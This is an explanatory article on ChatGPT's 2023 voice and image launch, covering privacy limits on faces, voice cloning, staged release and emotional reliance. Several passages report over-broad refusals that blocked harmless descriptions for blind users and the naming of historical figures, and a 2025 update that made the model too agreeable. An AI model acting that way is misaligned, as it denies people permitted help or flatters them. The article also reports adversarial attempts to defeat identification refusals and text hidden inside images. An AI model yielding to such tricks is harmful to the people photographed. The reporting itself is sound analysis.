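# OpenAI's "ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak": The September 2023 Launch of Voice and Image Input

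## How OpenAI prepared voice and image input, late 2022 to September 2023

On 25 September 2023 OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial intelligence company, announced that people would be able to show pictures to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and hold spoken conversations with it. In the announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*, OpenAI promised both features to paying subscribers within two weeks and to other users after that.

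OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months before the launch of voice and image input, as a program that answered typed questions with text. It ran on a language model called GPT-3.5, software that had learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. In March 2023 OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text. Subscribers could send it text straight away, but not images. According to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, image input was still a research preview closed to the public, and the company was preparing it with a single outside partner.

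OpenAI finished training GPT-4V ("GPT-4 with vision"), the version that reads images, in 2022, so training did not hold up the release of image input. The date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which appeared on the same day as the September announcement. A system card describes a model's risks, the safety tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer added. In March 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still working to speed up image input, according to *Everything you need to know about GPT-4*, while Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI was running additional safety tests. Both explanations for the delay may well be true, but only the safety work left a public record.

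### The pilot with Be My Eyes

The single partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers by live video. By the summer of 2023 it had more than half a million users and 6.7 million volunteers, but some users still held back from calling. In a speech on 6 July 2023, printed as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024), its chief executive, Mike Buckley, said that some did not want a stranger looking at their messy kitchen, and others worried about taking a volunteer away from someone who needed the help more.

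GPT-4V offered a way around both. A user photographs something, gets a written description and can ask follow-up questions. A small group of Be My Eyes employees began testing it in early February 2023, according to OpenAI's page *Be My Eyes*. Be My Eyes first called the tool Virtual Volunteer, then renamed it Be My AI in July because the testers thought the old name didn't fit.

The pilot ran from March to early August with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. According to Buckley, they had held more than 7,000 sessions by early July. OpenAI reported that by September the group had grown to 16,000 testers, who were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each.

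Jonathan Mosen, a blind employment agency executive in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. When Mosen photographed the dispensers in a hotel bathroom, the app identified which held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel, gave the capacity of each bottle and described the tiles. But it also described nonexistent buttons on a remote control. Mosen told both stories to The New York Times, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted in July. Other testers encountered similar errors. The app told one about an item that was not on a menu, and Buckley told the convention of the National Federation of the Blind that it had wrongly described a colleague's white cane as having a red tip.

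Researchers call such inventions hallucinations, and their matter-of-fact tone bothered testers. A blind user often cannot catch the mistake by glancing at the remote control, as a sighted person can. OpenAI wrote that errors became rarer and less severe during the test, and that testers noticed better reading of printed text, but it published no error rate, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

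Be My Eyes therefore warned people not to rely on the tool for health or safety, such as reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists for allergens or crossing the street, and never to let it replace a white cane or a trained guide dog. Users could also leave the AI session at any point and call a human volunteer to check an answer or to help when the AI had failed to give one. It was not always clear which everyday tasks were safe to give the tool. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023) repeated the warning about canes and guide dogs but also suggested using the tool to read restaurant menus, a task on which a tester had caught it inventing a dish. When the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed blind people in 2023, almost everyone who had used Be My AI had something good to say about it, but one participant would not trust it with crucial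 tasks.

### The dispute over faces

The app's handling of faces caused more anger than its errors did. Testers wanted to know what the people around them looked like, and the app described them for a time but had stopped by the middle of 2023. When Buckley photographed the federation's president on stage on 6 July, the system blurred the president's face, and Mosen began to receive messages that faces had been obscured for privacy reasons.

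Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, explained the company's worry in the New York Times article that the Deccan Herald carried. GPT-4V could recognise some people, mainly public figures with a Wikipedia page. It could identify OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from his face, but not other employees. It might misidentify people who were only close to being famous, for instance by confusing one technology executive with another. OpenAI also feared what the model might say about a stranger's gender or emotional state. The law was another concern, because Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including faceprints, which are sets of facial measurements that can identify a person.

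The wider case for restraint is that facial recognition could help strangers track people down. In Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a woman who declines to give a man her number in a bar. Today that ends the matter, but if the man could photograph her and look up her face, he might appear at her home or workplace the next day. Lee notes that Google built such technology and held it back, and that Clearview AI, which runs a search engine for faces, agreed to stop selling it to private customers only after a lawsuit under the Illinois law.

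According to Agarwal, GPT-4V could not have done this to the woman in the bar, because it mostly recognized famous people. The argument therefore applies more to what later models might do, and to the precedent a company sets by releasing the first one, than to the 2023 model. But the worry about names had some basis. David Redmond of Vision Ireland, a sight-loss charity, who did not oppose face descriptions, reported that Be My AI had once given him someone's name without his asking.

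Blind users answered that they were asking only for what sighted people already have, the ability to look at a passer-by, a family photograph or a mirror. On Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully, a listener in Malaysia called the restriction "paternalistic moral policing" and asked what other visual information companies might withhold next, giving audio description of nudity as an example. The listener credited Mosen with the idea that companies could address the privacy worry by not keeping the images for long.

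The restriction tightened in September before it eased. On the 8th, a user of AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, was delighted to report that the app was describing faces again. Within days, it was refusing to describe any part of a photograph with a person in it. Peggy Kern, another Living Blindfully listener, took a selfie to find out how an outfit looked and got a notice about sensitive content, with no description of the clothes or the room.

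Be My Eyes publicly took its users' side on 18 September. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), the company distinguished between identifying a face, which means saying who someone is, and describing it. It accepted that identification raised legal questions that would take time to settle, but its users wanted "basic facial and human descriptions", enough to check their own appearance or follow what was happening in family photos.

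This distinction almost completely resolves the bar scenario, since "a man with a short grey beard" does not help anyone find out where the man lives. It helps less with OpenAI's other concern. Ordinary descriptions include gender, age and mood, and a model can get these wrong or infer them from a stereotype without naming anybody. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of people who used Be My AI, one participant was glad to learn from a picture that a friend was East Asian, while three others reported that the tool had got someone's gender wrong. Another participant sensibly suggested that the tool should mention a woman's grey hair without concluding that she is old.

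The descriptions came back the morning after the statement, shortly after Be My Eyes had updated its privacy policy. Nobody publicly explained what had changed. When Redmond asked, Buckley confirmed that the feature was working and referred back to the statement. Mosen had told listeners that the obstacle was Illinois, and had heard that the companies were considering checking users' locations, which would have left blind people without descriptions only in Illinois.

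A week later OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the Be My Eyes product describe faces and people without naming them, and that it hoped one day to let blind people identify people the way sighted people do. In a statement from Be My Eyes (2024), its vice chair, Bryan Bashin, said that the testers' feedback and data had convinced OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions. Bashin had an interest in giving this account, but OpenAI's reasoning in the system card, which rests on the benefit to blind users, is consistent with it. The arrangement was an exception for one app. For ChatGPT's general users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse most questions about who a person is or what traits they have, and it left open, as a question for the public, whether blind people should get special treatment.

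### The developer trial

ChatGPT's customers would want different things from GPT-4V than Be My Eyes' blind users did, so OpenAI gave the model to more than a thousand further testers over three months, in what it called a developer alpha. It examined a sample of the requests they sent in July and August 2023, looking in particular for attempts to identify people, get medical advice, and solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

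One fifth of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" This is the only share OpenAI published. Because it combines "who" questions with "what" and "where", outsiders can't tell how often people asked the model to identify someone by their face, which is the figure most relevant to the dispute over faces. OpenAI also listed the kinds of risky requests it found, which included asking the model to diagnose conditions, recommend treatments and advise on taking medication. Some requests raised privacy concerns. The company paid special attention to pictures of children, possibly biased answers, and attempts to infer a person's mood or health from a photograph.

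The medical requests mattered because the model made medical errors that a patient might not notice. OpenAI had also engaged red teamers, people who look for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model before its release, and some of them had medical training. They found that GPT-4V could answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly another. It could also mix up left and right, because the right side of a scan conventionally shows the patient's left side. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical use. The traffic had shown that people would still ask it medical questions, and the company used what it found there to refine its tests and safeguards.

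### How Voice Engine works

The voice feature that launched in September 2023 used three models in sequence. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribed the user's words, the language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. OpenAI had first developed the text-to-speech model in late 2022 and later gave it the public name Voice Engine.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model is trained on recordings of speech paired with their transcripts, and learns to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text. The recordings cover many voices, accents and speaking styles, so the model learns both how words generally sound and how their pronunciation varies between speakers.

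To produce speech in a particular voice, the model needs a 15-second recording of the speaker, a transcript of that recording, and the new text to be spoken. It generates the audio through diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step, with each step bringing the audio closer to how the speaker would say the new text. The model doesn't need to be retrained or adjusted for the speaker because it has already learned in general how voices vary, and it uses the recording only to determine which voice to produce.

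That last feature makes it easy to copy a stranger's voice. Voice Engine takes the speaker's voice as an input, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each new one. If it had to be retrained on hours of studio recordings, an impersonator would need a cooperative speaker, or at least a lot of material and some technical skill. A voicemail greeting or a clip from a social media video can easily contain 15 seconds of speech, and copying another person's voice only requires a different clip. The method itself doesn't require the speaker's consent or knowledge.

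OpenAI had tested the early model internally on a mix of public and private voice samples, so it had reason to know how well the technology worked. From the summer of 2023, it demonstrated the technology to senior policymakers in several countries. For ChatGPT, OpenAI put the safeguard outside the model by not letting users supply voice samples. They could choose only from voices provided by actors OpenAI had hired.

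### Casting the five voices

OpenAI worked with independent casting directors and producers, who helped write the casting criteria. They looked for actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages, and for a voice that felt "timeless", was easy to listen to and inspired trust and confidence. That last aim was somewhat at odds with reports from Be My Eyes testers in the same months that the model already sounded too confident when it made mistakes.

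The call for talent went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions from voice and screen actors in under a week. For the audition, they recorded a script of ChatGPT replies about subjects such as mindfulness, travel plans and the user's day. The casting team picked 14 actors, then presented a shorter list of favourites to OpenAI. OpenAI says it discussed the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards with each actor before they committed. An internal team then chose five voices, which OpenAI named Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors flew to San Francisco to record in June and July.

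All of this comes from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The company published it during a dispute over whether Sky resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson, so it had a reason to defend its choices. OpenAI says that each actor receives "compensation above top-of-market rates" and will keep receiving it for as long as its products use the voice. It gives no sums, and it withholds the actors' names to protect their privacy.

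## What the post of 25 September 2023 said, and how access widened afterwards

On 25 September, OpenAI presented the voice and image features mainly as things to use at home. It suggested photographing a landmark on holiday and talking about it, photographing the fridge to decide what to have for dinner, and circling a maths problem in a photo so that ChatGPT could give hints to a parent and child. It also suggested using voice for bedtime stories and for settling arguments at the dinner table.

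Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan for individuals, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for companies, got the voice and image features first. Image input worked on all platforms, and mobile app users could draw on a picture to direct the model to one part of it. Voice worked only in the iPhone and Android apps, where users had to turn it on in the settings and pick one of five voices.

ChatGPT could "hear" only in a loose sense, because the language model in its chain of three models (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) received Whisper's transcript rather than the sound of the user's voice. It therefore missed an anxious or sarcastic tone unless the words conveyed it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced a later voice system, acknowledged that the original chain could lose information between models and that its replies were slow and stilted. The chain did have one safety advantage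 that OpenAI didn't mention in 2023, which is that a model that reads only a transcript cannot recognise a speaker's voice or guess where they come from by their accent.

Much of the press coverage repeated OpenAI's examples. Popular Science's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users* described a demonstration video in which ChatGPT made up a story about a hedgehog named Larry. Sankaran (2023), in *ChatGPT now has power to ‘see, hear, and speak’*, put the bedtime story and the dinner table debate directly under the headline. NBC San Diego called the launch OpenAI's biggest update since GPT-4 and described it as part of an arms race with Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The Washington Times (2023) was among the outlets that reported OpenAI's warning about impersonation.

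### The safety statements

The rest of the post was about safety and mostly described what OpenAI had already done. The company warned that criminals could use the voice technology to impersonate public figures or commit fraud. It wrote that it was therefore using the model only for voice chat, with voices from actors it had worked with directly. OpenAI was describing the product at launch and did not promise to keep to voice chat or preset voices, so it could offer custom voices later without breaking its word.

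The post named two risks of image input: false statements about people, and reliance on the model's reading of a picture when a mistake could do serious harm. Red teamers had tested the model in areas including extremism and scientific proficiency. OpenAI had also taken "technical measures to significantly limit" what ChatGPT could say about people, because the model was not always accurate and people are entitled to privacy. It still wanted ChatGPT to discuss pictures that happened to have someone in the background, which Be My Eyes users had said they valued. "Significantly" is vague, but readers could compare the claim with the refusal rates in the system card.

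In the post, OpenAI discouraged higher-risk uses "without proper verification", but the only specialised field it mentioned was research. Be My Eyes' warnings to its own users had been much more specific. OpenAI also warned that the model transcribed English text well but did poorly with some other languages, especially those in non-Roman scripts, and it advised non-English users against using ChatGPT for transcription.

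The warning about scripts appears under image input, so it presumably concerns text in pictures, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now hear, speak, see, and understand multimodal prompts* took it to be about Whisper, which transcribes speech. The warning also left out the people who most needed it, such as the English-speaking tourist, the first user OpenAI imagined in the post, who can't tell when ChatGPT has garbled a Thai sign as a Thai reader could.

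OpenAI made only two commitments about the future in the post. It expected to use feedback to improve the limits on what ChatGPT says about people, but did not say how it would measure improvement. It also said it would extend both features to developers and other users "soon after" the first two weeks. It gave no date, but the release dates show how long this took.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the voice safeguards in the same way as the image limits. The system card covers work done "specifically for image inputs", and OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) describes the post as a demonstration of the user interface. The voice safeguards therefore came with no published tests. This matters less for impersonation, because ChatGPT's users could not give the text-to-speech model a voice to copy. But preset voices don't stop people from trusting a spoken answer too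 much or growing attached to the speaker, and OpenAI published no tests of those risks either.

### Spotify's copied voices

On the day of the post, Spotify announced a pilot that used OpenAI's voice technology to translate podcasts into other languages in the podcasters' own voices. It had worked with Dax Shepard, Monica Padman, Lex Fridman, Bill Simmons and Steven Bartlett. The first episodes were in Spanish, with French and German to follow over the next days and weeks. OpenAI mentioned the pilot immediately after its own voice actors, and wrote that it was working with others "in a similar way".

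The similarity is not obvious. The pilot translated podcasts, which is a different use from voice chat, and it deliberately copied the podcasters' voices. The podcasters were public figures, whom OpenAI had just named as possible targets of impersonation, not actors hired to supply a voice for an assistant. Like the actors, they had agreed to the use of their voices. The pilot is therefore consistent with OpenAI's rule only if the test is consent, and OpenAI never stated that test in the post.

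A consent rule permits far more products than a rule that limits the technology to voice chat, but someone has to check that the consent is real. This is easy with five well-known hosts, but would be much harder for a product that let thousands of customers upload recordings. But the first episodes also featured guests, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Fridman interviewed, and the actress Kristen Bell. Spotify wrote that it had worked closely with the hosts, but it did not mention whether the guests had agreed or whose voice would speak their translated words.

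### The case for releasing gradually

OpenAI said a staged release would let it improve its safeguards along the way and give the public time to prepare for more powerful systems. Testers can't think of everything that millions of people will try. When red teamers showed GPT-4V the flags of different states and asked which state to move to, for example, it favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI expected broad use to reveal many more weaknesses like this. Starting with a small group lets the company find and fix faults before more people are exposed to them. It also gives others time to adapt, such as a bank that identifies its customers by voice and needs to change its procedures before convincing copies of voices become cheap to make.

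The main objection is that the faults harm the people who discover them. The blind users in the Be My Eyes pilot had at least signed up to test something. Subscribers who pay for a finished feature may not realise they are part of a trial, and OpenAI earns money from their subscriptions whatever the results. A commercial launch is also hard to reverse, because rivals are releasing similar features and customers come to depend on the product.

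OpenAI has reversed some releases, though. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing in July 2023 because the feature could reproduce the full text of a page on request. It restored browsing on 27 September, two days after the voice and image post. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, because the update made the model too agreeable. The notes list improvements to the model on 25 April and the reversal on 29 April.

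Both changes were recent. Removing something people have lived with for longer is harder, as OpenAI found when it retired GPT-4o itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash under the hashtag #Keep4o, found users who felt they had lost a friend. One called their companion Rui and did not accept that Rui could exist on any other model. OpenAI was moving these users to a newer model, but a withdrawal for safety reasons would presumably meet the same resistance. Gradual release therefore works best when the company finds serious faults before many people have become attached.

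The actual schedule can be reconstructed from the release notes, the November 2023 announcement of image input for developers, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*.

| Date | Who began to get access | Time since the post |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | Plus subscribers: voice and images | Same day |
| 6 November 2023 | Developers: image input | Six weeks |
| 21 November 2023 | Free users: voice | Eight weeks |
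| 13 May 2024 | Free users: image input, with usage limits | Seven and a half months |

OpenAI released the features in stages and kept its promise to developers fairly quickly. In November, developers also received a text-to-speech model with six preset voices.

There is less evidence that what OpenAI learned at each stage determined when it began the next. Image input went through the Be My Eyes pilot and the developer trial before any subscriber saw it, then took more than seven months to reach free users. Voice had no comparable public record of testing, but it was open to everyone within eight weeks. The short wait is defensible if impersonation was the only worry, because the preset voices already dealt with most of it. But OpenAI published nothing about what it learned in those eight weeks. The free release of voice also came during a crisis at the company. Android Authority's *Everyone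 can now speak to ChatGPT for free* (2023) placed it between Sam Altman's firing and his return as chief executive.

OpenAI did not say why free users waited longer for image input than for voice. One guess is that computing capacity may explain the delay better than caution does. Free users got image input on the day OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which it described as much faster than GPT-4, and OpenAI limited their messages according to usage and demand.

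The best evidence for gradual release came later. In July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-Live voice models to ChatGPT users worldwide and promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. It had built some of its safety tests from recordings users had chosen to share, selecting cases the existing voice models did not yet handle well. This is how gradual release is supposed to work, with the faults of one release becoming tests for the next. It also supports the objection to gradual release, because real users had received those poor answers first.

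### Emotional reliance on a speaking assistant

One subject of those tests was emotional reliance, a risk OpenAI had not mentioned in the 2023 post. There were early signs that people would use voice for personal matters as well as recipes. Marketing AI Institute's *ChatGPT Can Now See, Hear, and Speak (And It's a Big Deal)* reported that the technology journalist Kevin Roose had already used it to analyse a dream and talk about stress at work.

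OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) that a human-like voice might make people more likely to treat a model as a person and to trust it when it was wrong. During early testing, some users had spoken to the model in ways that suggested they were forming a connection with it.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then ran a controlled trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine groups. The voice groups used Advanced Voice Mode, which succeeded the 2023 chain of models and uses a single model to take in and produce speech. The neutral voice was more professional and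 the engaging voice more expressive, in both what they said and how they sounded. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or excessive use.

At equal amounts of daily use, the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and showed less problematic use. The differences were small; the largest, for dependence in the engaging voice group, was a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. The advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

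The qualification "at equal amounts of daily use" matters because voice changed how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16. Across the whole trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. If longer use causes some of that harm, voice could leave people worse off by keeping them talking, even if it is no more harmful than text minute for minute. The trial cannot settle this, because the researchers did not assign people to long or short sessions, and people having a bad month may have talked for longer.

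There are other reasons for caution. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness might have come from the holidays or the time of year. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes, so they poorly represent the people most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

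Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations held outside the trial in October and November 2024, looking for signs of emotions such as loneliness or affection. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, Fang and colleagues found more emotional content in text than in voice. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, whereas participants in the trial were assigned to one or the other.

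The signs were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode, which still used the three-model chain, than in the newer Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to the newer mode. *ChatGPT with voice opens up to everyone on iOS and Android*, a news report on the November 2023 free release reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, had called the original mode a "stilted robot voice". Evidently, it did not have to sound especially human for people to confide in it. In a separate analysis of about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, Phang and colleagues found that most rarely or never showed a given sign, while a small number, whom an average can hide, showed it in more than half of their conversations.

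GPT-Live is much closer to human conversation. It listens while it speaks, and says "mhmm" to show that it is following. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the main model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, where higher is safer, against 0.88 for its predecessor. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. But OpenAI chose the test cases because older models had handled them badly, which should if anything have favoured the new model, so the lack of improvement is a little discouraging.

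The cases were deliberately difficult, so the score does not mean that 18 per cent of ordinary replies encourage reliance. A figure for ordinary use would have to come from the monitoring OpenAI promised at launch, when more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT through voice, dictation and similar features.

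## Limits on analysing people in images, from the 2023 tests to 2026

OpenAI published tests of image input in the GPT-4V system card, but none of its first voice feature. The main safeguards concerned pictures of people. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify someone, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions about a person that the picture could not support.

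### What GPT-4V refused to say about people

The obvious case of person identification is a user uploading a photo of a stranger and asking who it is. OpenAI also included requests to say whether two photos show the same person. A comparison doesn't produce a name, but someone who already has a named photo of a person could use it to find them in other photos.

OpenAI used public collections of face photographs to test how well the model recognised gender, race and age, and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. It still trained the model to refuse most questions about sensitive traits, such as "how old is she?", because a tool that is equally accurate for everyone can do harm in the wrong setting. Software that sorted job applicants' photographs by race, for example, would be harmful even if it made no mistakes.

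Ungrounded inferences are a different problem, because the picture doesn't contain the answer. OpenAI's examples were "what job does she have?" and "who is more dangerous?" A model that answers anyway has to guess, and its guesses tend to follow stereotypes. When testers showed an early version a picture of a woman and asked for advice for her, its answer was about body weight and body positivity, whereas the launch version declined to answer. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

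To teach the model to refuse ungrounded inferences, OpenAI collected examples from its red teamers and had people review them before adding them to the training data. Each example paired a photo and a question with the reply the model should give. When the question was "What is this person's personality type?", the reply was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI did not describe its training examples for identifying people in the same detail.

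OpenAI also trained the model to refuse illicit requests that combined words and pictures. A sentence and a photo can each be harmless but together form a request for help with a crime. OpenAI made training examples by replacing some of the words in harmful text requests with images, and people then removed the examples that no longer made sense.

### What the refusal rates meant

| Kind of request | Share refused | Refusals in the intended short style, before and after the extra training |
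|---|---|---|
| Person identification | More than 98% | Not given |
| Sensitive traits | Not given | Not given |
| Ungrounded inferences | 100% | 7.5%, then 50% |
| Illicit advice | 97.2% | 44.4%, then 72.2% |

At a 98 per cent refusal rate, GPT-4V would have failed to refuse at most 20 in 1,000 requests to identify someone. OpenAI also reported that it had reduced the model's identification accuracy to 0 per cent, so any names in those 20 replies should have been wrong. A wrong name protects the privacy of the person in the photo but could harm the person named instead. OpenAI's launch post included false statements about people as one of its two image risks. At the published refusal rate for illicit advice, the model would not have refused 28 in 1,000 requests.

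The last column measures a less serious problem, the style of refusals. OpenAI counted only concise refusals as correct in style, so a long-winded one failed this test but counted as a refusal. After training, half of the refusals to make ungrounded inferences were still too long.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and gave no sample sizes in the text. The omission matters most for the perfect score. If a model refuses all of 50 test requests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. With 3,000 requests, that upper limit would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Some of OpenAI's test sets are small. One category of a different refusal test, reported in the system card for the later models o3 and o4-mini, contained only 30 prompts (OpenAI, 2025).

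The rates also don't measure unnecessary refusals. A model can score 100 per cent by refusing every question about a picture with a person in it. Be My Eyes users had complained of roughly this behaviour before the launch. OpenAI acknowledged that its refusals were "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it would work to make them more precise, but it published no figure for how often GPT-4V refused harmless questions.

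### A limit on behaviour, not ability

The 0 per cent accuracy suggests that GPT-4V was declining to answer, not that it was unable to recognise anyone. In OpenAI's accuracy tests, the model had to choose among five answers, so guessing at random would have been right about 20 per cent of the time.

In the card's appendix, OpenAI charted the model's ability to identify people when it did answer. OpenAI tested whether the model could pick a person out of several pictures after seeing a reference photo, and whether it could name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image. The photographs came from public collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and OpenAI used its own employees as examples of less well-known people. The model could recognise public figures, as Agarwal had said in the Deccan Herald article.

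OpenAI therefore chose to withhold an ability the model had. This makes the limit easier to adjust, as the exception for Be My Eyes showed, but also easier to bypass. A cleverly worded request may overcome a trained refusal, but it can't extract a name the model never learned. To counter the common tactic of placing forbidden text inside an image, OpenAI also added separate software that read any text in an uploaded picture and checked it against the same rules as typed text.

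The refusal to identify people did little for the privacy of celebrities, because a determined user could find their names with other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported in 2023 that Google's chatbot, Bard, deleted uploaded pictures of people, while the company's image search tool, Lens, correctly identified Sam Altman. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred the person and then suggested other ways to find out who it was. The refusal was more useful for preventing false identifications and for setting a default before models became better at recognising strangers.

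### How later models did

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported no new image risks beyond those described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. It applied the same categories to voices, which the new model could hear directly. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the model refused 98 per cent of the requests to identify a speaker that it should have refused, up from 83 per cent in an early version.

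OpenAI relaxed its treatment of sensitive traits. GPT-4o was meant to give a hedged answer about a speaker's accent, such as that the person sounded British, but still refuse questions about the speaker's intelligence. OpenAI moved race into the category of ungrounded inferences, because a voice doesn't reveal it. These distinctions are more sensible than a blanket refusal but harder to teach. The deployed model handled 84 per cent of the test requests correctly, up from 60 per cent, and the errors could have been improper guesses or needless refusals.

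The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini is more informative about images because OpenAI reported results for ordinary requests separately from adversarial ones, in which the tester tries to get round the model's refusal. OpenAI compared both models with the earlier o1.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person identification, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person identification, adversarial | 77% | 88% | 95% |
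| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 82% | 81% | 92% |

Out of 1,000 adversarial requests for identification, about 230 would have succeeded against o1 and 50 against o3. That is a large improvement, but it also shows that a single figure like the 98 per cent of 2023 is hard to interpret when nobody knows how hard the testers were trying. The scores for ordinary ungrounded inferences are slightly below GPT-4V's 100 per cent, but OpenAI may have used different questions, so the models did not necessarily get worse.

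This appears to be the latest system card with scores for identifying people, and OpenAI now lists the system described in the card as no longer in production. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a new set of image tests covering hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not identifying people. OpenAI used the same set in an October 2025 addendum on GPT-5 and again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it reported that the new model generally did better than its predecessor.

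OpenAI may well still test identification internally, but the public has less information about it in 2026 than it had in 2023, even though the models have become much more capable.

### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI's main public rules do not directly address whether ChatGPT will identify people in photos. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including trouble with chess positions and panoramic photos, but does not mention identifying people.

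The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a general privacy rule. The model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For public figures, it may provide facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm, such as the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. The rule does not mention faces. OpenAI's most recent explicit statement on identifying people in images is in the o3 card, where it wrote that it trained its reasoning models to refuse to identify a person from an image. It mentioned no exception for public figures, although the privacy rule alone could be read as allowing the model to name a mayor in a photograph, since the mayor's identity is hardly private.

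The most specific rules apply to customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban facial recognition databases that include people without their consent, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Customers may not classify people by their biometric data or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. They also may not infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

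Several of these bans resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, which OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises for customers. OpenAI's versions are stricter in places. The Act prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, while OpenAI requires consent however the customer got the pictures. The Act's ban on real-time identification applies to law enforcement and has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person. OpenAI's ban applies to everyone, although the company may exempt particular partners from some of its rules.

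These policies deal with the most dangerous uses, such as building a database, but not specifically with everyday ones, such as photographing a stranger in a bar and asking for a name. That request might break the general ban on compromising other people's privacy, but in practice the stranger's protection depends on the model being trained to refuse, and OpenAI has stopped publishing scores for these refusals in these cards.

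### Three questions from 2023

In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI asked whether models should identify public figures "such as Alan Turing" from their images. It has not published a clear answer, and its refusals may be broader than necessary. A forum post, *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, relays a user's report that ChatGPT declined to name the figure in a famous religious artwork, saying it would not identify real people, "including religious or historical figures". This is a single unverified report, but it illustrates how a broad rule can block harmless requests, such as naming Turing, who died in 1954, in a well-known portrait.

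OpenAI also asked whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures. It has answered this for the uses that worry regulators most, with its bans on classifying people and on reading emotions at work and school. It has no equally clear public rule for someone who asks whether a friend looks sad in a holiday photo. OpenAI's list of the refusals it trained into o3 includes identification and ungrounded inferences but not sensitive traits. It may have relaxed its refusal to infer those traits from images, as it did for accents, though it did not say so.

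In practice, the Be My Eyes arrangement gave blind people special treatment, but only for descriptions and only in one app. The 2026 policies allow case-by-case exceptions for uses that benefit society and have suitable safeguards. A similar arrangement could qualify, but the only example the policies give is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The rules still do not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 hope of letting blind people identify others as sighted people do.

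### Working out where a photo was taken

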